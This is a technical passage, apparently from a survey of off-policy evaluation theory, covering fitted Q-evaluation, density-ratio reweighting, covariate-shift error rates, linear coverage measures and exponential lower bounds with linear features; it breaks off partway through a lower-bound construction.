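Enlarging a function class can make it incomplete. In this example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, but adding the basis function above makes it incomplete. Adding a constant function as well makes it complete again, because the two basis functions can then represent any pair of values.

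For neural networks, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues assume that r + γPf has smoothness p for every network f in their class. This assumption is stronger than smoothness of the true Q-function alone. It holds if the mean reward and the transition density both vary smoothly enough with the current state and action, since averaging over the next state removes any kinks in f. A deterministic system does no such averaging, so kinks in f generally remain in Pf and the assumption can fail.

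Chen and Qi need a much weaker condition. As J grows, the instruments must approximate the Bellman images of functions built from the basis with an error that goes to zero, at any speed. They note that LSTD satisfies this automatically. Under their density assumptions, averaging over the next state smooths these functions enough for a growing basis to approximate the result. The condition does not guarantee stability at a fixed J, as the two-state example shows.

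Minimax estimators move the requirement to a second class of functions, called critics, which test whether a candidate Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation. Critics play the same role as the instruments in two-stage least squares. Guarantees usually require the critic class to be rich enough to detect every candidate's Bellman error.

### Reweighting instead of completeness

The density-ratio weights that van der Laan and Kallus propose make FQE stable in the two-state example. If the target policy's discounted visits start from the states in the data, 5% of them are to state 1 and 95% to state 2. The regression then gives

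w′ = 1.8w × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 2)/(0.05 × 1² + 0.95 × 2²) = 0.91w,

so the error shrinks every round. After 100 rounds, about one ten-thousandth of it is left.

With exact weights, their theorem does not require completeness. If the class contains the true Q-function, only the statistical error and the error from stopping after finitely many rounds remain. If it does not, the rounds converge to a function whose error is at most 1/(1 − √γ) times that of the best function in the class, or about 20 times at γ = 0.9.

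In practice the weights have to be estimated, which adds a term to the bound. This term depends on the product of the relative error in the weights and the distance from the function class to the Bellman update of a candidate Q-function. It disappears if the class is complete. If the class is incomplete but contains the true Q-function, the bound includes the weight error raised to the power (2p+d)/d. With p = 2 and d = 2 this power is 3, so a 10% error in the weights contributes about 0.001, setting constants to 1.

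Van der Laan and Kallus estimate the weights with fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, an iterative method they introduced in a 2026 companion paper. The combined procedure needs one class that contains the true Q-function and another that contains the density ratio, which must also be bounded above and away from zero. It therefore replaces completeness with assumptions about the density ratio, a second unknown function that can also depend on all d coordinates.

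They tested the combined procedure on a version of CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With γ = 0.98 and 50 data sets of 25,000 transitions each, reweighting reduced the mean absolute error in the policy value from 6.0 to 5.1 and improved the estimate in 44 of the data sets. The mismatch was fairly mild, since the weighted data had a median effective sample size of 76% of the original. In their small finite-state examples with a larger mismatch, unweighted FQE converged slowly or diverged, while exact weights kept it stable.

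## How a mismatch between the two policies adds to the error

The convergence rates so far are for a fixed mismatch between the two policies, so the mismatch affects only the constant factor. That factor can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. When the density ratio is unbounded, the mismatch can also make the rate itself slower.

Here μ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, ν is the distribution of the target policy's discounted visits, and w = ν/μ is the density ratio.

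### Bounded density ratios

Suppose w never exceeds b. For any error function h,

∫ h² dν = ∫ h² w dμ ≤ b ∫ h² dμ.

By a step called a change of measure, the L2 error under the target policy's visits is therefore at most √b times the L2 error under the data distribution. In the machine example, b is 90. The faulty candidate in the first section, which was wrong only about servicing a machine in good order, had an L2 error of 0.2 under the data distribution and 1.9 under the target policy's visits, a ratio of √90. Since b does not depend on n, the exponent of n stays the same.

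In one-step regression, the mismatch increases the error of the best estimators by less than this. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, report that for p ≤ 1 the minimax squared error is of order (bσ²/n)^(2p/(2p+d)). Thus n records from the data distribution give the same order of error as n/b records from the target distribution, and the L2 error grows by a factor of b^(p/(2p+d)) instead of √b. With b = 100, p = 1 and d = 10, this factor is 1.5 instead of 10. Offsetting it takes 100 times as many records, while offsetting a factor of 10 would take 10^12 times as many. The √b bound allows for all the error to fall where the data are scarcest and the target policy goes most often. An estimator can avoid this by averaging over neighbourhoods wide enough to contain sufficient records in the sparse region.

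### Repeated Bellman steps

Each round of FQE adds a regression error, and later rounds carry it forward. Let e_k be the error of round k, meaning Q_k minus the function r + γPQ_(k−1) that the regression was trying to fit. Unrolling the rounds, as in the proof of Theorem 1, gives the error in the policy value after K rounds:

E₀[e_K] + γE₁[e_(K−1)] + … + γ^(K−1)E_(K−1)[e₁] + γ^K E_K[Q₀ − Q].

Here E_j averages over the state and action that the target policy reaches after j steps. Let w_j be the density of that state-action pair divided by μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

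|E_j[e]| ≤ √(E_μ[w_j²]) · ‖e‖,

where ‖e‖ is the L2 size of e under the data distribution. If the square root never exceeds M and no regression error exceeds ε, the total is at most Mε/(1 − γ), plus a last term that vanishes as K grows.

The multiplier M appears only once in each term because each term compares the target policy's distribution at step j directly with the data. The mismatch therefore does not compound from step to step, unlike in an importance-sampling weight.

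For the machine, the target policy starts in a cell with 9% of the data and then stays in a cell with 1%. The square root of one over the cell's share is 3.3 at the first step and 10 at every later one, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum of these square roots is 93. In a log of a thousand days with output noise of standard deviation 1, the regression error has an L2 size of about 0.063. Multiplying this by 93 gives a bound of 5.9 on the error in the policy value, about twice the actual standard error of 2.8.

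The mean of w² under the data also equals 1 + χ²(ν, μ), where χ² is the chi-square divergence E_μ[(w − 1)²]. This mean can be finite even when w is unbounded. But bounding the L2 error under ν requires a bound on w itself, unless h is restricted.

### How the multiplier grows with dimension

Suppose the d coordinates are independent in the data, each with density 0.5 + x on the interval from 0 to 1. Each coordinate's density ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, but the joint density ranges from 0.5^d to 1.5^d, so the ratio p_max/p_min is at least 3^d. At d = 10, the square root of this ratio is at least 243, and with γ = 0.9 the factor in Chen and Qi's Theorem 1 is at least 2,430.

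If the target policy's visits have the reverse density, 1.5 − x in each coordinate, w reaches 3^d at one corner of the cube. Few visits come close to that corner, so the chi-square measure is much smaller. The mean of w² is 4 log 3 − 3, or about 1.39, for one coordinate and 1.39^10, or about 28, for ten. Its square root for ten coordinates is about 5.3, much less than 243, the square root of 3^10, but the square root still grows exponentially with d.

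In a second example, the data are standard normal in every coordinate, and the target policy's visits have the same distribution shifted by 0.5 in each coordinate. For one coordinate, w(x) = exp(0.5x − 0.125). This w has no upper bound, but the mean of its square is exp(0.25). For d coordinates, the mean of the square is exp(0.25d), which is about 12 at d = 10 and 270,000 at d = 50.

| Coordinates, d | Linear densities: √(max w) | Linear densities: √(mean of w²) | Shifted normals: √(max w) | Shifted normals: √(mean of w²) |
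|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 | infinite | 1.3 |
| 10 | 243 | 5.3 | infinite | 3.5 |
| 50 | 8 × 10^11 | 4,100 | infinite | 520 |

A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to notice in any one coordinate. The best rule for guessing from a single coordinate whether a record came from the data or from the target policy's visits is right 60% of the time, but the best rule using all 50 coordinates is right 96% of the time. A million records with 50 coordinates have an effective sample size of about four by the usual measure, n divided by the mean of w².

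Assuming a bounded density ratio therefore becomes more restrictive as d grows. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2021) examines the corresponding assumption in causal inference, called strict overlap. It requires every patient's probability of treatment, given the recorded covariates, to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η > 0, which keeps the density ratio between treated and untreated patients within fixed limits. The paper proves that under strict overlap, the difference between the two groups' covariate means, averaged across covariates, must shrink towards zero as the number of covariates grows, unless the covariates are strongly correlated.

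A similar limit holds for the target policy's visits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of ν from μ is the average of log w under ν, so if w never exceeds b, the divergence is at most log b in any dimension. If the data are standard normal, Talagrand's transportation inequality then implies that the means of ν and μ are at most √(2 log b) apart, so the root mean square shift per coordinate is at most √((2 log b)/d). With b = 100, this is 0.43 at d = 50 and 0.10 at d = 1,000.

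Recording more measurements makes it more plausible that the next state depends only on the recorded state and action, as a Markov decision process requires. But it also makes a small density ratio less plausible, unless the two policies lead to different values of only a few coordinates. If 3 of the 50 normal coordinates shift by 0.5, the mean of w² is exp(0.75), or about 2.1.

### Unbounded ratios and slower rates

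When the data grow sparser towards a point that the target policy visits, w may be unbounded and the exponent can fall. Most research on this problem concerns covariate shift, in which the training and test inputs have different distributions but the function to be learned is the same.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure the mismatch by comparing the probabilities of small balls. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x, and scale the space to have diameter 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest t for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

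μ(B(x, r)) ≥ C r^t ν(B(x, r))

for almost every point x that the target distribution visits and every radius r up to 1. A bounded density ratio gives t = 0. If the data density falls to zero like |x|^t around a point where the target density is positive, the exponent is t. If the target distribution puts probability on a region with no data, t is infinite.

The definition also covers target distributions with no density. Suppose the target policy for the robot arm with 12 state and 6 action coordinates is deterministic. The action is then a function of the state, so the state-action pairs it visits lie on a 12-dimensional surface in the 18-dimensional space. If the data spread over all 18 dimensions, t = 18 − 12 = 6.

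Kpotufe and Martinet study classification, where each record carries a label of 0 or 1. Suppose the probability of label 1 has smoothness p ≤ 1, and nothing limits how often the two labels are almost equally likely. If the target distribution is spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional set, the best classifier's excess error falls as

n^(−p/(2p+d+t)).

The mismatch has the same effect as t extra dimensions. For the robot arm, d + t is 12 + 6 = 18, so confining the target policy to a 12-dimensional surface does not improve the error rate when the data do not concentrate there.

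The matching lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so knowing the density ratio cannot restore the faster rate. Records from the target distribution do restore it. By Kpotufe and Martinet's formula with p = 1, a million records spread over the robot arm's 18 dimensions reduce the error about as much as 16,000 records on the surface.

The transfer exponent depends on the worst-covered point. Pathak and colleagues replace it with an average over the target distribution:

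ρ_h(μ, ν) = ∫ 1/μ(B(x, h)) dν(x).

About nμ(B(x, h)) records lie within distance h of x, so averaging them leaves a noise variance of about σ²/(nμ(B(x, h))). The quantity σ²ρ_h/n is this variance averaged over the points that matter. For a kernel estimator with bandwidth h and a function of smoothness p ≤ 1, they prove that

mean squared error ≤ c[L²h^(2p) + (M² + σ²)ρ_h/n],

where c is a numerical constant, L is the smoothness bound and M is the largest size of the function. As in ordinary regression, the first term is bias and the second is noise. If ρ_h grows no faster than h^(−α) as h shrinks, the best h gives an L2 error of order

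n^(−p/(2p+α)).

When there is no mismatch and the data are uniform on the d-dimensional cube, α = d and this is the familiar rate. Pathak and colleagues prove that, on the unit interval, no estimator can improve on this exponent in the worst case over all pairs of distributions with a given α ≥ 1.

One of their examples has a uniform target distribution on the unit interval and a data density proportional to x^κ, so records are scarce near 0. The transfer exponent is κ, which gives an L2 rate of n^(−p/(2p+1+κ)). The similarity measure gives α = κ and a faster rate of n^(−p/(2p+κ)), because only a small share of the target distribution lies close to 0. With p = 1 and κ = 3, halving the error takes 64 times as many records by the first formula and 32 times by the second, compared with 8 times with no mismatch.

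Even the second formula overstates the error for this pair, because it uses the same bandwidth everywhere and a wider one is better near 0. Choosing the best bandwidth at each x and balancing bias and noise again gives an error rate of n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many records. The lower bound still holds because its class includes pairs more irregular than this one.

Both measures are infinite when the coordinates have no upper limit. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, instead uses the average of μ(x)^(−s) over the target distribution, where μ(x) is the data density. Let s* be the value of s above which this average becomes infinite. For p ≤ 1 and densities that change little over short distances, a nearest-neighbour estimator with a locally chosen number of neighbours has a squared error of about

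n^(−min(s*, 2p/(2p+d))),

up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Zamolodtchikov also proves lower bounds with the same exponents over classes of such distributions.

Suppose the data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the target policy's visits follow one with mean m. Then s* = 1/m. The density ratio is unbounded for m > 1, but with p = 1 and d = 1 the error exponent stays the same until m exceeds 1.5. At m = 4, the L2 error falls only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many records, compared with 8 times as many when m is at most 1.5.

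A dataset of n records seldom reaches beyond log n, so an estimator has almost no information about the function there. With a million records, this limit is about 14, and 3% of the target policy's visits lie beyond it.

With ten such coordinates, the usual rate is already so slow that the exponent does not change until m exceeds 6, but the constant grows. At m = 2, Zamolodtchikov's bound on the squared error includes a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. In high dimension, then, a mismatch may increase the error mainly through the constant.

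### From one regression to many steps

These theorems concern a single regression. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) uses the same kind of similarity measure for data from a Markov process, which is closer to a behaviour policy's log. The data still include direct, noisy observations of the function to be estimated.

The upper bound of Pathak and colleagues extends to FQE if every round uses new data and r + γPQ_k stays equally smooth from round to round. Each term in the unrolled sum is then the average of a regression error over the target policy's distribution at step j, so the bound applies with that distribution in place of ν. The step at which ρ_h grows fastest determines the exponent. The lower bounds also carry over for L2 error in the Q-function, since γ = 0 is a special case, but they do not account for how long horizons and unbounded ratios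 interact.

In *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026) prove a multi-step result in which mismatch slows the rate. They study fitted Q-iteration, which resembles FQE but improves the policy in every round. Each action is an entire function, such as a map of radiation intensity, so ordinary densities do not exist. They instead require the error at the learned policy's actions to be at most a constant times the error on the logged actions raised to a power θ ≤ 1. When θ < 1, the bound on the error at the policy's actions shrinks more slowly than the error on the logged actions.

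In the paper's example, the logged actions are rough functions, the policy may choose only smooth ones, and a gap separates the two sets. An error in the j-th frequency component of the Q-function is about j^(−9/4) on the logged actions and j^(−2) on the policy's actions. The ratio of the second to the first grows without limit as j increases, so no constant multiple of the error on the logged actions can bound the error on the policy's actions. A bound does hold if the error on the logged actions is raised to the power θ = 8/9. The learned policy's shortfall in value then shrinks as n^(−2/9), up to logarithmic factors.

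### Mismatch that the function class can detect

Density ratios compare two distributions in every detail, but an estimator's errors may be unable to pick up most of the differences. If the Bellman error e always belongs to some class F, it is enough to compare how the two distributions average functions in F. The restricted chi-square divergence does this:

χ²_F(ν, μ) = sup over f in F of (E_ν[f])²/E_μ[f²] − 1.

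For a candidate Q-function with Bellman error e, the error in the policy value is E_ν[e]/(1 − γ). By the definition of χ²_F, this is at most √(1 + χ²_F) · ‖e‖/(1 − γ). If F contains every function, the supremum in that definition occurs at f = w and χ²_F equals the ordinary chi-square divergence, while restricting F to a smaller class cannot increase χ²_F.

*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan, Jia and Wang, 2020) proves an upper bound on the error of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with linear functions, and a nearly matching minimax lower bound. Both bounds depend on a restricted divergence between the target policy's long-term distribution and the data distribution.

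For linear functions the supremum has a closed form. Let φ(s, a) be the vector of features, φ̄ its mean under ν, and Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ]. Then

1 + χ²_F = φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄.

In the example with shifted normals, take the features to be a constant and the d coordinates. Under the data, Σ is the identity matrix. The target mean is 1 for the constant and 0.5 for each coordinate, so

1 + χ²_F = 1 + 0.25d.

At d = 50 this factor is 13.5 for linear functions, compared with 270,000 for all functions. A million records are then equivalent to about 74,000 records without a mismatch, instead of four. The factor is smaller because the average of a linear function depends only on the means, which shift modestly.

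This improvement requires the Bellman error to be linear, which holds if the linear class is Bellman complete. If the true Q-function is linear but the class is not complete, the error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the data cover the features well.

### Why richer classes lose the advantage

The same example shows what happens as the class grows. For polynomials of degree at most k, expanding w in Hermite polynomials gives

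1 + χ²_F = 1 + s + s²/2 + … + s^k/k!, with s = 0.25d.

These are the first terms of the series for exp(0.25d), the value for all functions.

| Function class | 1 + χ²_F at d = 10 | 1 + χ²_F at d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Quadratic | 6.6 | 92 |
| Cubic | 9.2 | 420 |
| Polynomials of degree 10 | 12.2 | 80,000 |
| All functions | 12.2 | 270,000 |

For any fixed degree, the restricted divergence grows only as a power of d. But a sieve must add basis functions as n grows, or its bias stops shrinking. The added functions let it approximate w more closely, so the restricted divergence rises towards the unrestricted one.

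Ji and colleagues' bound for neural FQE has a similar multiplier, κ, which is the average of √(1 + χ²_F) over the H steps of an episode, where F is a class of functions. Their bound on the error in the policy value is proportional to κH². They point out that κ never exceeds a multiplier based on the largest density ratio and is often much smaller. However, F depends on their networks, which grow with the number of episodes, so κ may change as data accumulate.

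The richness of the function class matters even more for L2 error under the target policy's visits. If an error is zero except on a narrow bump around one point, its mean square under ν is about w times its mean square under μ, where w is the density ratio at that point. If the class contains narrow bumps everywhere, the ratio of the two mean squares can therefore be about as large as the largest density ratio.

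Smoothness preserves part of the advantage because a function with bounded slopes cannot have a bump that is both narrow and tall. If the data density is at least p_min, such a function with L2 norm ε has absolute value at most about ε^(2/(d+2)) everywhere. The error under any target distribution, even one concentrated at a single point, therefore has the same bound, which shrinks more slowly than ε. At d = 10 the bound is of order ε^(1/6).

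### Coverage for linear estimators

Before 2026, results on linear off-policy evaluation used several measures of coverage. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) proposed one that includes many of them as special cases. Its analysis of LSTD assumes only that the true Q-function is linear in the features and that the matrices LSTD inverts, Σ and A below, are invertible.

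Let φ′ be the features of the next state and the target policy's action there, and let φ₀ be the mean features at the start. LSTD solves a linear system with the matrix A = E_μ[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ]. Their coverage measure is

C = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀.

For large n, the error in the policy value is at most of order V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C/n), where V_max is the largest possible value. The leading term has no separate factor for the number of features, because the estimate only has to be accurate for one starting distribution. The n required can still depend on the number of features and on how close A is to being singular.

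The formula has an interpretation as a simplified decision process. Let B be the matrix whose product Bφ is the best linear prediction of φ′ from φ. Starting from φ₀ and applying B repeatedly produces a sequence of predicted features. If their discounted sum converges, call it, multiplied by 1 − γ, φ_B. Then

C = φ_Bᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ_B.

This has the same form as the restricted divergence for linear functions, but uses predicted features instead of the actual ones. If the class is Bellman complete, the predictions are exact on average and the two measures are equal. With one feature for each state-action pair, C equals the mean of w². For the machine, this is 0.9²/0.01 + 0.1²/0.09, or about 81.

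Without completeness, the predicted features can differ greatly from the real ones. In the earlier two-state example, where the feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, the best linear prediction multiplies the feature by 1.2 at every step, although the real feature never exceeds 2. Starting from state 1 with γ = 0.83, the coverage is 1.3 when computed with the real mean feature, but C, which uses the predicted one, is 720, even though the density ratio never exceeds 2. C is this large because γ is close to 5/6, where LSTD divides by zero.

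The predictions can also be accurate where it matters even when they are wrong for individual records. Amortila and colleagues prove that C is at most 1 if the features include a constant, the predicted features grow by less than a factor of 1/γ per step, and the mean feature vector is the same for the starting distribution, the data, and the next state paired with the target policy's action. The full distributions may still differ.

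### Deterministic policies and smoothed coverage

In a common setting, actions are continuous, the behaviour policy adds Gaussian noise to them, and the target policy is deterministic. Density ratios are then infinite, because the probability that a record contains exactly the target policy's action is zero, even if many records contain actions very close to it.

Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, handle this problem by spreading each target action over a small window of radius σ. The spreading takes place only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. With d_A action coordinates and a data density bounded below, the density ratio after smoothing is of order σ^(−d_A). If a regression error h has slopes of at most L in the action, its average size under the target policy's visits is at most of order

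σ^(−d_A/2)‖h‖ + Lσ.

A narrow window makes the first term large, and a wide one makes the second large. If ‖h‖ falls as n^(−1/2), the best σ and the resulting bound are both of order n^(−1/(d_A+2)).

Their theorem gives a rate for the loss in value from the policy that fitted Q-iteration learns. It requires fresh data in every round, a Bellman-complete function class and bounded transition densities. The class must also be small enough for the regression error to fall at nearly the rate n^(−1/2), as with neural networks of fixed size. For residuals with smoothness β ≤ 2 in the action, the loss falls at the rate n^(−β/(d_A+2β)), up to logarithmic factors.

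When the next state is an exact function of the current state and action, the proof must also smooth the d_S state coordinates. For β = 1, the rate is then n^(−1/(d_S+d_A+2)). The table applies these formulas to the robot arm, which has 12 state and 6 action coordinates.

| Setting | Rate | Records needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of actions | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Continuous actions, β = 2 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as many |
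| Continuous actions, β = 1 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Continuous actions, deterministic transitions, β = 1 | n^(−1/20) | about a million times as many |

Up to logarithmic factors, the last rate equals the sup-norm rate for a function with p = 1 and d = 18. The mismatch therefore causes a curse of dimensionality in a function class that would otherwise avoid it.

Haußmann and colleagues prove lower bounds with the same exponents for both continuous regimes. The hard problems for action smoothing have one state and slightly higher rewards on a small ball of actions at an unknown location. The learner has to try about σ^(−d_A) balls, each often enough to detect a difference of σ^β. This bound holds however the learner chooses its actions.

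The bound for deterministic transitions is more limited because it applies only to learners whose states are drawn from a bounded density, for example by a simulator that restarts at random states. In the hard problems used to prove it, every action leads to the centre of the state space, where the better rewards are. A learner that follows a trajectory reaches the centre after one step, so the state dimension does not worsen its error rate.

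The function classes in these lower bounds grow with n, and Haußmann and colleagues leave open whether lower bounds with the same exponents hold for a fixed class. The loss falls at nearly n^(−1/2) if the transition densities are bounded and a fixed set of linear features can distinguish actions equally well in every state. For the families with hidden bumps, the factor multiplying n^(−1/2) in that result grows as n^(d_A/(2(d_A+2β))), so the rate is again the slower one.

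These theorems concern learning a policy, but the error can shrink just as slowly when evaluating a fixed one. With one state and γ = 0, the value of a policy that always takes the same action is the mean reward at that action. If the recorded actions are spread over d_A dimensions and the mean reward has smoothness β, the best estimate of the policy's value has an error of order n^(−β/(2β+d_A)).

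## Exponential lower bounds with linear features

Smoothness alone gives slow rates, so a natural remedy is to assume more structure. Suppose the Q-function is exactly linear in m known features, such as the outputs of a pre-trained neural network:

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_mφ_m(s, a).

Only the m coefficients are unknown. The number of features m is separate from the number of continuous coordinates d. For example, fifty features might summarise a camera image with thousands of pixels, and a problem with finitely many states has d = 0 but may use hundreds of features. The J basis functions of a sieve are also features, but J grows with n to reduce bias. Here there is no bias to reduce, so m stays fixed.

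In ordinary regression, this assumption removes the curse of dimensionality. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the data cover every direction equally, about m/ε² records give an error of ε at any point, regardless of d. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 records. Off-policy evaluation can still need exponentially many records, because the Bellman equation can amplify errors at every step.

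### Errors that double at every step

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved this for episodes of H steps without discounting. The Q-function of every policy is linear in the features, with separate coefficients for each step. The data cover all feature directions equally at each step, so the matrix E[φφᵀ] is the identity divided by m. No data distribution can have a larger smallest eigenvalue, since the eigenvalues sum to at most 1.

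Their construction is easiest to follow with m = 8 and H = 3. Each step has four ordinary states and one special state.

- **Transitions:** Action 1 leads from any state to the next step's special state. Action 2 leads from an ordinary state to the ordinary state with the same number. From the special state, both actions lead to the next special state.
- **Features:** Each of the eight pairs of an ordinary state and an action has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the others. The special state has the value 1/2 in the four coordinates that belong to action 1, so its feature vector also has length 1.
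- **Rewards:** Ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, when they pay 1 or −1 at random, with mean r₀. The special state pays exactly 4r₀, 2r₀ and 2r₀ at steps 1, 2 and 3.
- **Data:** The eight pairs appear equally often at every step, and the special state never appears.

Every episode starts in the special state, so every policy has value 8r₀. Linearity requires the special state's value to be half the sum of the four ordinary values for action 1, and the rewards ensure this at every step.

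FQE works backwards from the last step. With 800 records per step, each pair has 100 records, so its mean reward at step 3 has a standard error of about 0.1. The estimate for the special state is half the sum of four such means. Their errors are independent, so the estimate's standard error is also about 0.1.

At step 2, every label for action 1 is the estimate just made for the special state. All four ordinary values therefore have the same error, and half the sum of four equal errors is twice that error. The error doubles again at step 1.

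| Step | True value, ordinary state with action 1 | True value, special state | Standard error, special state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | r₀ | 2r₀ | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2r₀ | 4r₀ | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4r₀ | 8r₀ | 0.4 |

With m features, the error grows by a factor of √(m/2) per step, so a standard error of ε requires about

(m/ε²) · (m/2)^(H−1)

records at each step. For m = 8 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 records when H = 1 and about 210 million when H = 10.

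No other estimator can avoid this growth. The policy value is 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is 1/8. The two cases produce the same data except for the rewards at the last step, which are like tosses of a fair coin in the first case and a slightly biased coin in the second. Telling the coins apart takes on the order of 1/r₀² = 64 tosses. For general m and H, the bias shrinks to (m/2)^(−H/2), so any method needs on the order of (m/2)^H samples to estimate the value to within a constant. Wang and colleagues also give a version with exact rewards and random transitions, so noise in either can cause the problem.

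This example lacks both a bounded density ratio and Bellman completeness. The density ratio is infinite because the target policy visits only states that the data never include. Completeness also fails. Suppose a candidate assigns the value v to the special state at step 3. Its Bellman update at step 2 is v for each ordinary state with action 1, and 2r₀ + v for the special state. A linear function that matches the update at the ordinary states must give the special state 2v, which equals the update there only if v is the true value, 2r₀. The restricted chi-square divergence is modest, with 1 + χ²_F equal to 8 at each step, but its guarantee requires the Bellman error to be linear.

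The example also doesn't contradict Chen and Qi's Theorem 1, which requires data everywhere. When r₀ = 1/8, the candidate that is 0 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1/8 on the last step's data and none on earlier data, yet its estimate of the policy's value is off by 1. Its Bellman errors are larger in the special states, where there are no data. A single record from one of those states would reveal r₀.

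### Discounted problems

In discounted problems, the same coefficients apply at every time step. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) reports a result by Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) showing that even infinite data may be useless in this setting.

Two states and one feature are enough to show how this can happen. State A pays nothing and leads to state B, which leads back to itself and pays an unknown reward. The feature is γ in A and 1 in B, so the values are γθ and θ. If the data contain only state A, the Bellman equation there is

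γθ = 0 + γ · θ,

which holds for every θ. With γ = 0.9, the feature's mean square in the data is 0.81 out of a possible 1. The feature coverage therefore looks good, but the data contain no information about θ.

Chen and colleagues studied what happens when feature coverage lies between this level and the best possible. They let the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ] be q/m, with q between γ² and 1. When mγ² > 1, they construct problems in which an error of ε requires at least on the order of

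m / (γ²(q − γ²)ε²) · exp(c·mγ²)

samples, for some constant c > 0. The bound becomes infinite at q = γ², as in the example with two states, but is exponential in m even with the best coverage, q = 1.

The construction divides the features into groups of K and gives each group its own level in a chain of states. With each level up the chain, the features multiply the value by √K and discounting multiplies it by γ. The effect of a small reward at the bottom therefore grows only if Kγ² > 1, and K can be at most m, which explains the condition mγ² > 1. With γ = 0.9 and K = 3, each level multiplies the required number of samples by 2.43. Ten levels use 30 features and multiply it by about 7,200, while 30 levels use 90 features and multiply it by about 4 × 10^11.

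These problems have only one action, so the target and behaviour policies are identical. Evaluation is difficult because the data are separate transitions drawn from other parts of the state space. It would be easy with complete trajectories from the starting state.

Chen and colleagues also prove that FQE with linear regression works when the distribution shift is low. They require the mean square of any linear function at the next state, with the target policy's action, to be at most C times its mean square in the data, for some C < 1/γ². A similar bound must hold for the starting state, with any finite constant. The regression penalizes large coefficients. Each round then multiplies the inherited error by a factor below 1, and about m²/ε⁴ samples are enough, ignoring logarithms and assuming that the coefficient vector has length at most of order √m.

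With ten features, ε = 0.1 and constants set to 1, this is about a million samples, compared with 1,000 for regression. The condition is also strict, since C must be below 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and below 1.02 at γ = 0.99. In the two-state example, C is exactly 1/γ².

### Exact data from the best locations

The previous examples would be easy with better-chosen data. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) therefore lets the data collector choose any state-action pairs and gives the learner the exact reward and transition distribution at each one. The collector knows the class of possible problems, but must choose all the pairs before finding out the specific problem or target policy.

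When transitions are deterministic, each pair gives one equation for the coefficients:

(φ − γφ′) · θ = r,

where φ′ is the feature vector at the next state and the target policy's action there. If φ and γφ′ have equal components along some direction w, the equation contains no information about θ in that direction. Since φ′ can have length up to 1, this cancellation is possible whenever the component of φ along w is no larger than γ. To learn about that direction, the data must include a pair whose features lie close to w or −w, in a small cap at the edge of the unit ball.

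The collector does not know w in advance, so it must cover the caps in every direction. The number of pairs needed is at least one divided by the fraction of the sphere's surface that two opposite caps occupy. At γ = 0.9, this lower bound is 10 for three features and about 84 million for 21 features.

This difficulty differs from the one in Wang and colleagues' example, where noise is essential because, with exact data and a finite horizon, m well-chosen pairs at each step determine all the coefficients. Zanette shows that the infinite-horizon lower bound holds for both evaluation and policy learning. If the collector selects individual pairs instead of running policies, the bound holds even when every policy has a linear Q-function. In one of the hard policy-learning problems, however, a learner that can choose its next action after seeing earlier results needs only m trajectories of one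 step each. It uses them to find w, then looks in the correct cap.

### Bounded density ratios without completeness

The density ratio is unbounded in all of these constructions. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that even a bounded ratio would not be enough if the only assumption about the function class was that it contained the true Q-function (realisability). Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

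In the hard problems, every policy has a density ratio of at most 16 at every time step. The class contains only two functions, one of which is the Q-function of every policy. This is a special case of linear features with m = 2, but the number of samples needed still grows with the number of states, S.

The problems have a large pool of intermediate states, some of which are "planted". From the starting state, action 2 leads to a randomly chosen planted state, and no policy can reach the unplanted states. A planted state leads to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. State X gives a reward of 1 forever, Y gives 0, and Z gives α/β, so every state in the pool has the same value, and the planted states cannot be identified from the Q-function.

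| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool that is planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of pool records leading to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of pool records leading to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 at the start | γ²/(4(1 − γ)) | γ²/(2(1 − γ)) |

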